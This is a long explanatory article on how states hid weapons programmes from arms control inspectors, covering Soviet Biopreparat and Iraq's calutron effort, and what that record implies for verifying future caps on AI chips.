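# Hidden Weapons Stockpiles and Facilities in Arms Control: How They Were Concealed, How They Were Found, and What the Record Implies for Hidden AI Chips

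## What counts as a hidden weapon under an arms control agreement?

Arms control agreements limit or ban particular weapons, and most rely on each state to report what it holds. Some states have signed and then continued to make or keep weapons they had promised to give up. The Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an agency that outwardly made vaccines and drugs. Iraq produced germ weapons and built calutrons, electromagnetic machines that can enrich uranium for bombs. Syria left chemical munitions off the list it gave inspectors in 2013. North Korea built a uranium enrichment plant that no outsider saw until 2010.

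A weapon counts as hidden under an arms control agreement when a state has agreed to report it, or not to have it, and conceals it from those with a right to know. Secret weapons do not always meet this definition. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, but it dismantled the programme before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 (US Department of Energy, 2021). Having the weapons did not breach the treaty, because South Africa had not yet joined it.

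### The rules and who checks them

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows nuclear weapons only to the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them. It must also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear material. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, this duty covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Some material can legally be kept outside these checks, such as fuel for naval reactors under a special arrangement with the agency. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the agency's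 workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright. Members must declare their stocks and production plants and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also inspects parts of the civilian chemical industry. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member state. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that, in practice, states do not invoke such rights when the suspected state has a great power as its patron.

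Nobody checks whether members comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty took effect in 1975, and 189 states have joined it and promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germ weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union held a veto on that council.

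Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating what verification might cover. Their working group on strengthening the convention had five working days left when it adjourned in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Compliance and verification is one of seven areas on which the group is due to report to a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the convention in September 2025. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* concludes that such a system could help members compare information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

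After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council imposed disarmament terms on it. *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with nuclear weapons. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. The inspectors would start from Iraq's declarations, but UNSCOM could add any location it chose. The ban on Iraqi exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required of it.

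Arms control treaties seldom ban concealment itself. In the database of 33 treaties used by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, all seven bans on concealment are in two-party treaties, as are all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means (a state's own remote ways of watching others, such as satellites and signals interception). Under the multilateral treaties, a state may shield anything from outside view, but it commits a breach if it has a banned item or fails to declare it.

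### Declarations, correct and complete

A declaration is a state's formal list of the weapons, materials and sites that an agreement obliges it to report. The state usually submits one large report when it joins, which sets the baseline, and then updates it as it moves, uses or destroys items. Inspectors check the list at the sites by counting and measuring items, attaching seals and installing cameras. They also compare what they find with the state's records and, where they can get them, its suppliers' sales records.

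Correctness means that the entries on the list are true. Completeness means that nothing is missing from it.

Inspectors can test the correctness of a declaration by checking a random sample. Suppose a state declares 100 full containers, but ten are empty. Inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, and opening more raises that chance. This works because inspectors have a full list of the declared containers to sample from. An undeclared warehouse is not on any list, so their chance of finding it depends on whether they have information that points them to the right building. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that nuclear inspectors rely on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to share and on their own limited information, and investigate a site once they suspect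 it.

Inspectors can prove a declaration incomplete by finding one undeclared bomb, but if they find nothing, a bomb could still be in a building they did not visit. The IAEA therefore promises "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. In a paper on the completeness of nuclear declarations, it also concedes that it cannot deal with the problem effectively without a high level of co-operation from the state, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to withhold that co-operation.

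Syria, for example, told the OPCW in 2013 that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and inspectors could visit those locations. From 2014 on, the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It did not find the undeclared munitions until May 2026, after the government that wrote the declaration had fallen and its successor had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes the new government's ambassador to the OPCW, who told the journal *Arms Control Today* that he does not expect a declaration that is 100 per cent accurate.

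For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on correctness, or whether states' declarations were accurate. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, the agency set out to check completeness too, or whether states had declared everything they should. It does this partly through the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens a state's reporting and the inspectors' access. The IAEA reports that 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could say this only of the *declared* material in another 61. The broader conclusion takes a long time to reach. A 2026 EU statement to the agency's board, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), again puts the number of states with that conclusion at 75, with 63 evaluations unfinished.

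### Factories, stocks and misused sites

A state can leave a facility or a stockpile out of its declaration. An undeclared stockpile, such as Syria's rockets, consists of finished weapons, material or equipment held outside the declaration, and it can outlast the factory that made it by decades. An undeclared facility, such as North Korea's enrichment plant, is an unlisted site that makes or holds items the agreement limits. The IAEA's definition includes closed plants and plants still under construction, so a state can be in breach before it has produced anything. An outsider might notice the workforce and supply of equipment that a plant like North Korea's needs.

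A state can also cheat by using a permitted site for a forbidden purpose. The IAEA calls this misuse and gives the example of a reactor under safeguards in which the operator secretly irradiates undeclared uranium to make plutonium. Inspectors know where the site is, and may even have a camera in the building, but they don't know what it is really used for. The problem is worst with dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons uses. Germ weapons depend heavily on such equipment. A fermenter that grows vaccine cultures, for example, can also grow anthrax. Biopreparat took advantage of this by running many of its institutes openly as civilian laboratories and keeping their weapons work secret.

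One programme can involve all of these at once, and finding one part does not reveal the rest. An inspector who finds a hidden factory still has to determine where its output went.

### Four possible outcomes

A state may or may not be hiding something, and outsiders may be right or wrong about it, so there are four possible outcomes.

A weapon may be hidden and found. In June 1991 inspectors in Iraq photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a site they were trying to enter. A weapons programme may also be hidden and missed, as Biopreparat's purpose was for about sixteen years. A state may have no hidden weapons and be cleared, as Morocco was in 2024, when the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Or a state may be accused of hiding weapons it does not have, which is a false positive. The United States and Britain invaded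 Iraq in 2003 over alleged stocks of chemical and biological weapons, but search teams later found only old remnants.

It is hard to know how often concealment works, because an inspection that misses hidden weapons and an inspection of a site with no weapons both produce a report with nothing alarming in it. A miss can be recognised only after somebody finds the weapons or confesses to them. Nobody knows how many misses remain undiscovered, and a tally of famous exposures will make inspectors look better than they are. True and false allegations can also be hard to tell apart before inspectors reach the site, because both may rest on similar satellite pictures and the same sort of defector.

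### The main cases

The table gives the four main cases, with Iraq's two programmes on separate lines.

| Case | What the state hid | Start | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Germ weapons work inside Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989, through a defector |
| Iraq (nuclear) | Calutrons and the plants built for them | About 1982 | 1991, through a defector and inspections |
| Iraq (biological) | Germ weapons production and filled munitions | About 1985 | 1995, when Iraq admitted it under pressure from inspectors |
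| Syria | Chemical munitions and related material missing from its declaration | 2013 | Doubts from 2014; munitions found in May 2026 |
| North Korea | A uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon | About 2009 | November 2010, when North Korea showed it to American visitors |

The starting dates depend more on judgment than the exposure dates do. Syria's chemical arsenal was decades old by 2013, but the count starts that year, when Syria made its false declaration. North Korea's date marks the start of work on the enrichment hall that the visitors saw, though its interest in enrichment goes back much further. North Korea also fits the definition above least well, because it had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and the promise it broke was a political one, made in 2005, to abandon its nuclear programmes.

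### Why the question now arises for AI chips

The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, and some researchers and officials want states to agree to limit how fast AI advances. One way would be to cap the number of chips each state may hold, perhaps measured in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Like older arms control agreements, such a cap would rely on states' declarations, which are hard to check for completeness. Inspectors could count the chips in every data centre they were shown, but they could miss chips held elsewhere.

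A secret reserve would matter because it would let a state gain an advantage quickly. If two rivals each declare the same capped stock and one has another 50% hidden in storage, that state can leave the agreement and pull ahead as soon as it installs and powers the extra chips, while the other must first buy or make more. Arms controllers call this breakout. A cap is also harder to police than a ban in one respect. Any sarin bomb found in Syria is illegal, but an AI chip is an ordinary commercial product, and chips over the limit work the same as chips within it. An inspector who finds a few unlisted chips has shown that the declaration is incomplete, but would still have to estimate the total to show that the state is over its limit. Baker divides the verification of chip accounts much as it is divided for nuclear material, with separate measures against moving chips to undeclared locations,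 running them there, and tampering with them at known locations.

No such cap was in force at the start of December 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should stay in charge of military decisions made with AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither side has explained how that would work. That agreement covers how AI is used and doesn't limit the number of chips. The United States restricts chip sales to China, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as torn between bargaining over those controls and enforcing them harder. But export controls are one country's rules for its own sellers, so they don't require China to declare anything.

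The remaining works are proposals. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what the two countries could verify together. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys, for general readers, the methods one state could use alone and those both could use jointly.

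No agreement caps AI chips yet, and states and companies are buying them with no duty to report them to an international inspectorate. The first declaration under a future agreement would therefore have to cover years of purchases that no inspector saw. A reserve set aside before the signing would be missing from the baseline, as Syria's munitions were.

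## How did the Soviet Union keep Biopreparat secret?

Biopreparat used its official work on vaccines and drugs as cover for the civilian side of the largest germ weapons programme any country has built. Foreign inspectors had no right to enter its laboratories. Western governments gathered warning signs for a decade but could not agree on what they meant until the director of a Biopreparat institute defected in 1989.

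### The origins and size of the network

The United States renounced germ weapons in November 1969, and Britain then proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but accepted the idea in 1971. Soviet and American negotiators dropped a ban on research and a system of on-site checks from the British draft when they settled the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of Soviet germ weapons work. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and its programme violated the convention from the day the treaty took effect in 1975.

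Soviet scientists had lobbied for the expansion. Their field lagged far behind the West's, partly because until 1964 the state had enforced the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for the new programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and promoted genetic engineering as a source of new weapons. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme, and several said that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons and wanted the money and influence that military research brought.

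When Biopreparat was founded in 1973, the Ministry of Defence already had its own germ weapons institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk (now Sergiyev Posad) and Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and it kept them. Biopreparat answered to the same military office, the General Staff's 15th Directorate. Accounts differ on how much the agency mattered. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), the memoir of Biopreparat's former first deputy chief Ken Alibek, describes it as the hub of the whole system. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002), by David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in all the later Western visits to the sites, describes it as peripheral, a source of expertise and a respectable front. Zilinskas also judged that the military ran the larger and more important part. The question is hard to settle because the officers who ran the military institutes have never described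 their work except to deny that it was offensive.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Alibek and Handelman give a similar figure of more than 40. Staff estimates depend on who is included. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers across every ministry and all 65 years of the programme. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 Biopreparat scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

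At least seven or eight of the factories, such as Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, existed mainly to start mass production if a major war approached. According to Leitenberg, together they could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. Outsiders could not expect to see output on that scale in peacetime.

### The layers of secrecy

Biopreparat passed for part of the Soviet Union's large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. Soviet officials called this kind of cover story a "legend". The government also issued an order in 1974 to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so civilian institutes did unclassified research with the same techniques that weapons scientists used in secret.

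The disguise extended to people and buildings. Alibek was an army colonel but never wore a uniform, and he carried two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian employee. Biopreparat's headquarters was a Moscow mansion behind a concrete wall, guarded by the KGB. The staff once talked for days about a car with American diplomatic plates that had stopped briefly across the street.

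The Soviet authorities told people different things about Biopreparat's work depending on their clearance. They told the public that it involved drugs and vaccines. In briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Access to the offensive programme required an "F clearance", which very few people held at first. Zilinskas writes that the authorities guarded the programme more closely than the nuclear one because the treaty had made germ weapons illegal. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the armed forces planned to use what Biopreparat made.

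Some of this secrecy lasted after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet planners at length about military strategy. Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and found neither "biology" nor "biological". The planners may not have known about the programme, or they may have chosen not to mention it.

The claim about American weapons was false, but the United States had helped to spread it. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence misleading reports since 1965, and after the 1969 announcement a double agent passed on claims that a secret American programme was continuing. Officials in Washington stopped this in mid-1971. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and weapons scientists, concluded that the claims had not affected the decision to break the treaty.

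### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million with a military germ laboratory in a district called Compound 19. American satellite analysts were already suspicious of the laboratory. According to Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a dealer's description of declassified files, they had noticed tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens and double barbed-wire fences.

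News of the outbreak took six months to reach the West. That October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident, and an émigré told the CIA that 40 to 60 people had died. The agency thought the evidence was too weak to conclude that a weapon was responsible. After more detailed stories appeared in early 1980, its analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the previous spring, which nobody had known to search for signs of an accident (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

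The Soviet government answered in March 1980 that the victims had eaten tainted meat. Anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals soon carried articles that supported the story. Soviet physicians brought a fuller version to the United States in 1988. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that 64 of the intestinal patients had died. To explain why so many victims were men, Soviet officials suggested that the head of a household always got the largest portion of meat.

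Western experts disagreed about how much the outbreak proved. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified 1980 document, describes a split within the American government. Most members of an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the Sverdlovsk laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident had involved stocks of a germ weapon but did not think there was enough evidence of current production. Other sceptics pointed out that the convention allows research on defence against germ weapons, and that such research could also have led to an accident.

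Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, reviewed the evidence for the CIA and had deeper doubts. Much of the evidence was second-hand, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The same agencies had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge investigators later found unsubstantiated. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account, though he kept asking Moscow to allow an on-site investigation.

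He got his wish in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, grave inscriptions, and interviews with survivors and victims' relatives. From these they tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

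Sixty of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere were army reservists who had attended classes inside the strip that week, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that Monday, but blew from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the readings for the rest of April. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, up to 50 kilometres away.

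The victims' locations matched the wind direction on a single day, which tainted meat could hardly explain. The team concluded that spores had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that autopsy evidence also showed the victims had inhaled the spores. People kept falling ill for nearly six weeks, and American analysts had assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. Meselson and colleagues pointed instead to experiments in which spores survived for many weeks in the lungs of monkeys.

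Their study settled where the anthrax came from, but not what the laboratory had been doing with it. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. The range is wide because nobody knows how many spores it takes to kill a person, and a different assumption multiplies the estimate by 150. A release that small could have come from defensive research. American weapons specialists thought that pounds of spores had escaped, and Alibek later said that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to people who had worked in the Soviet programme, the accident happened because maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in a vent of the production plant.

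### What one defector changed

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to most accounts, though Zilinskas gives March. FAS reports that the programme he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

Satellites had photographed Soviet laboratories for years, but the photographs could not show what the laboratories were for, because a vaccine maker may also need cold stores, animal houses and incinerators. Pasechnik knew the purpose of the work and could describe its nature and scale. Kelly writes that Britain and the United States had an impressive collection of intelligence on the programme by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik's testimony to get their leaders' attention. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher then confronted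 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The two governments also learned from Pasechnik which institutes to ask to see.

The Soviet leadership kept its cover story after Pasechnik defected. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers in which officials argued over what to admit. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information about germ weapons with the West and saying that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

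Hoffman writes that the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but Hoffman's date fits a letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent to Gorbachev on 15 May. Zaikov gave a selective history of the programme, and Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. But Leitenberg believes that Gorbachev certainly knew the programme was illegal and offensive, and that he repeatedly denied its existence to Western leaders. British and American officials raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. When Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met his American counterpart in August 1990, his prepared notes included the line "We have no biological weapons."

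### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let a joint British and American team see some Biopreparat sites. The two sides spent months negotiating which sites the team would visit, for how long and on what terms, and the Soviet hosts used the time to clean up the laboratories and prepare a cover story for each. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. It had at most 15 members, including interpreters, and almost none had experience with arms control inspections.

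At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. They also tried to stop the visitors from examining a chamber built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not explain why the virus was there, or why the institute studied related viruses in a chamber designed to withstand explosions. In Leningrad, where Pasechnik had worked, the hosts said that similar chambers were for agricultural projects and that milling machines were for grinding salt.

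The visitors could not study documents, and they argued with their hosts about taking samples. They left without a "smoking gun", in Kelly's words, but the equipment matched what Pasechnik had told them and did not fit their hosts' explanations. Without his account, they would have had nothing independent to check those explanations against. Alibek, who had accompanied the team on the Soviet side, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. As a senior manager at headquarters, he also knew about more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik did.

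### The trilateral inspections and the closed military sites

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet collapse, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true, and that spring he publicly acknowledged the programme. He promised to close it but left the officers who ran it in their posts. More defectors then reported that the work was continuing, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain persuaded Russia to sign a three-way agreement on inspections.

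The agreement allowed visits to any non-military biological site in Russia at any time. Leitenberg and Zilinskas read it as promising access to the military sites too. Western teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, they saw evidence of work after 1975 that did not fit a civilian purpose, including large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines. Their hosts defined each site by legal ownership, so the visitors could not enter a suspicious building next door without giving up one of their four visits.

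Russia also demanded visits in return. When its inspectors asked to see two Pfizer plants in 1994, Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before the company would let them in. Kelly writes that the American drug industry's anger over those visits contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

The talks stalled over the rules for visiting military sites and over how much Russia would disclose about its past. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which Washington did not answer. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. Kelly also blames a shared lack of resolve, since Western governments had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed.

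Western aid programmes later gave outsiders access to former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and some assurance that the sites had turned to civilian work. The three main Ministry of Defence institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg, were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, and the US government was still questioning Russia's compliance in its annual reports. Zilinskas said in 2016 that the institutes were as secret as they had been in Soviet times. The best-known defectors came from Biopreparat and knew about the military side mainly from what colleagues there had told them. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

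## How did Iraq hide its calutron programme, and how was it found?

Iraq worked on calutrons for about nine years before outsiders found out, although IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research site twice a year. Most experts thought calutrons obsolete, Iraq could build them from ordinary parts, and the inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Outsiders discovered the programme in the three months after the UN's disarmament resolution of April 1991, through a defector, reconnaissance photographs and inspectors who chased a convoy.

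### A method the experts had dismissed

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with less than 1 per cent of the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs. A calutron separates the two by turning uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and sending it through a strong magnetic field, which bends its path. The heavier atoms follow a wider curve and land in a different collecting pocket. Each machine collects very little, so a bomb programme needs dozens of them, with huge magnets and a great deal of electricity.

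The United States built calutrons during the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and dropped them once another process, gaseous diffusion, was working. Much of the design information later became public. Analysts assumed that nobody would choose such a costly and laborious method again. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, call this assumption a major intelligence error and blame governments, the IAEA and independent experts alike. Both men took part in the 1991 inspections, and Kay led several.

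Calutrons suited Iraq better than analysts had supposed. The country had cheap electricity from dams, much of it unused. Its engineers also added computer controls, which the Americans had lacked in the 1940s, to reduce the machines' idle time. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, argues that modern computers and magnet techniques could transform the process for a state that did not mind the expense.

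At least one early warning came in 1979, when Iraq's interest in calutrons came to light at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva (Gsponer and Hurni, 1995, *Iraq's calutrons*). Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraqi officials later gave the raid as their reason for starting a secret enrichment programme. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid, but Iraq says its leaders decided to pursue it only afterwards. The raid may have persuaded the leaders to fund a large programme, even though Iraq's interest in enrichment began earlier.

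### Petrochemical Project 3

The programme's cover name was Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, a British-educated physicist, apparently led it. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq's whole nuclear effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991.

Iraq began work on calutrons in 1982 at Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, alongside work on centrifuges and other ways to enrich uranium. It decided against gaseous diffusion, partly because its officials feared that buying supplies for it would attract foreign attention.

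Iraq planned to produce enriched uranium at Tarmiya, a complex 45 kilometres north of Baghdad that cost an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion. A Yugoslav firm constructed the buildings to Iraqi designs. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 calutrons. Iraq then reused the plans for a second plant at Ash Sharqat, in the north. Iraq first conceived this plant as a substitute for Tarmiya, according to a UN-circulated correction to an inspection report, although Davis and Kay describe it as a duplicate, which might imply that Iraq wanted twice the output.

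When the Gulf War began in January 1991, eight separators were running at Tarmiya and workers were assembling another 17. Ash Sharqat was still under construction.

### How the work stayed out of sight

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and it had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at Tuwaitha. Thorne estimated that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors checked the nuclear material in these facilities and did not enter the buildings where Iraq was developing calutrons. The IAEA could request a special inspection of other places but had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so any suspicions those services had were unlikely to reach the inspectors.

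Iraq also cheated in the declared part of the site. It put uranium into a dummy fuel bundle meant for display, secretly irradiated the bundle in a Soviet-built reactor that the IAEA was inspecting, and extracted about three grams of plutonium. The amount was trivial, but the episode shows that regular inspections did not rule out cheating even in the part of the site that inspectors saw.

Export controls did not reveal the programme, because a calutron needs magnets, vacuum parts and electronics that any research laboratory can buy. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the largest iron pieces from Europe as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them into magnet parts. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have made intelligence agencies suspicious. Iraq did not make all the equipment itself. In September 1991 inspectors still wanted to find foreign-made calutron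 parts and the machines for winding the magnet coils, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Stricter control lists might not have helped, since Iraq also obtained controlled materials and machines for its centrifuges from a wide range of Western suppliers.

Tarmiya did not look like a secret weapons plant. It had no rows of fences or air defences of its own, because the surrounding district was a military zone closed to outsiders. Its power arrived by underground cable. Iraq's cover story was that the main hall made electrical transformers. One building had enormous air filters, and IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) presumes that they were there to save valuable enriched uranium and to stop telltale traces from escaping.

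Politics may also have helped Iraq hide the programme. The United States had leaned towards Iraq in its war with Iran, and the Osirak raid had left the IAEA annoyed with Israel. Davis and Kay offer this only as a possibility, and the technical reasons seem enough to explain why the programme stayed hidden.

### A factory bombed on a wrong guess

During the war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets into the largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The planners concluded the site was important, so American aircraft destroyed it in heavy raids, along with Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings.

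The coalition still did not know what it had bombed. The Iraqis' rush to save the machines had probably led to the destruction of the buildings, but it also left them with most of the equipment from a calutron plant, which they spent the next few months moving and burying.

### From the first declaration to the convoy at Falluja

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no nuclear weapons, and no materials or facilities of the kinds the UN had listed. The IAEA wrote back the next day to spell out what Iraq had to report. Iraq's second declaration, on 27 April, covered 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, a uranium plant at Al Qaim, and nuclear material that inspectors already knew about. According to the United Nations (1997), this declaration omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the plants that made the calutrons' uranium feed, and every site for centrifuges or weapon design.

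The first inspection team arrived in mid-May looking for centrifuges. Bombs had wrecked Tuwaitha, and the Iraqis had since damaged parts of it further by stripping out equipment and spreading rubble from elsewhere over the remains. At Tarmiya the team noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which a transformer factory would not need. The site did not fit a centrifuge or missile plant either, so the team photographed it and left unable to explain it.

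An Iraqi defector who fled the country during that first visit said that he had been an electrical engineer on a vast calutron project. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work then studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, and their analysis gave a far clearer picture. Their expertise mattered because few people still working had ever seen such a plant. The photographs also allowed the veterans, who had never met the defector, to check his story against the building. Davis and Kay write that the defector made the puzzle much easier to solve, whereas Thorne mentions only that information "surfaced" and gives more space to the veterans.

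Reconnaissance photographs meanwhile showed large discs for the inspectors to look for, which turned out to be parts of calutron magnets. According to Thorne, the Iraqis dug these up near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. Davis and Kay write that the Iraqis repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved discs near both Tuwaitha and Tarmiya throughout May and early June. More than 20 discs appeared on lorries.

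The second team began work on 22 June and found that the Iraqis had continued to destroy evidence at Tuwaitha. They had flattened two buildings so thoroughly that it drew attention to them. One was a physics building with a power supply far too large for its stated use. At a nearby workshop called Al Hamath, an Iraqi officer said that the staff repaired lorries, but the Iraqis later said that they machined parts. The workshop had heavy power and cooling supplies, and one of its cranes was strongly magnetised. The team concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

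On 23 June the inspectors tried to enter a military site at Abu Ghraib, where they believed the equipment was. Guards turned them away, but the inspectors photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy machinery moving inside. When Iraq let them in three days later, the site was empty. Iraq had received at least six hours' notice of each inspection until then, and the team decided to give none for the next.

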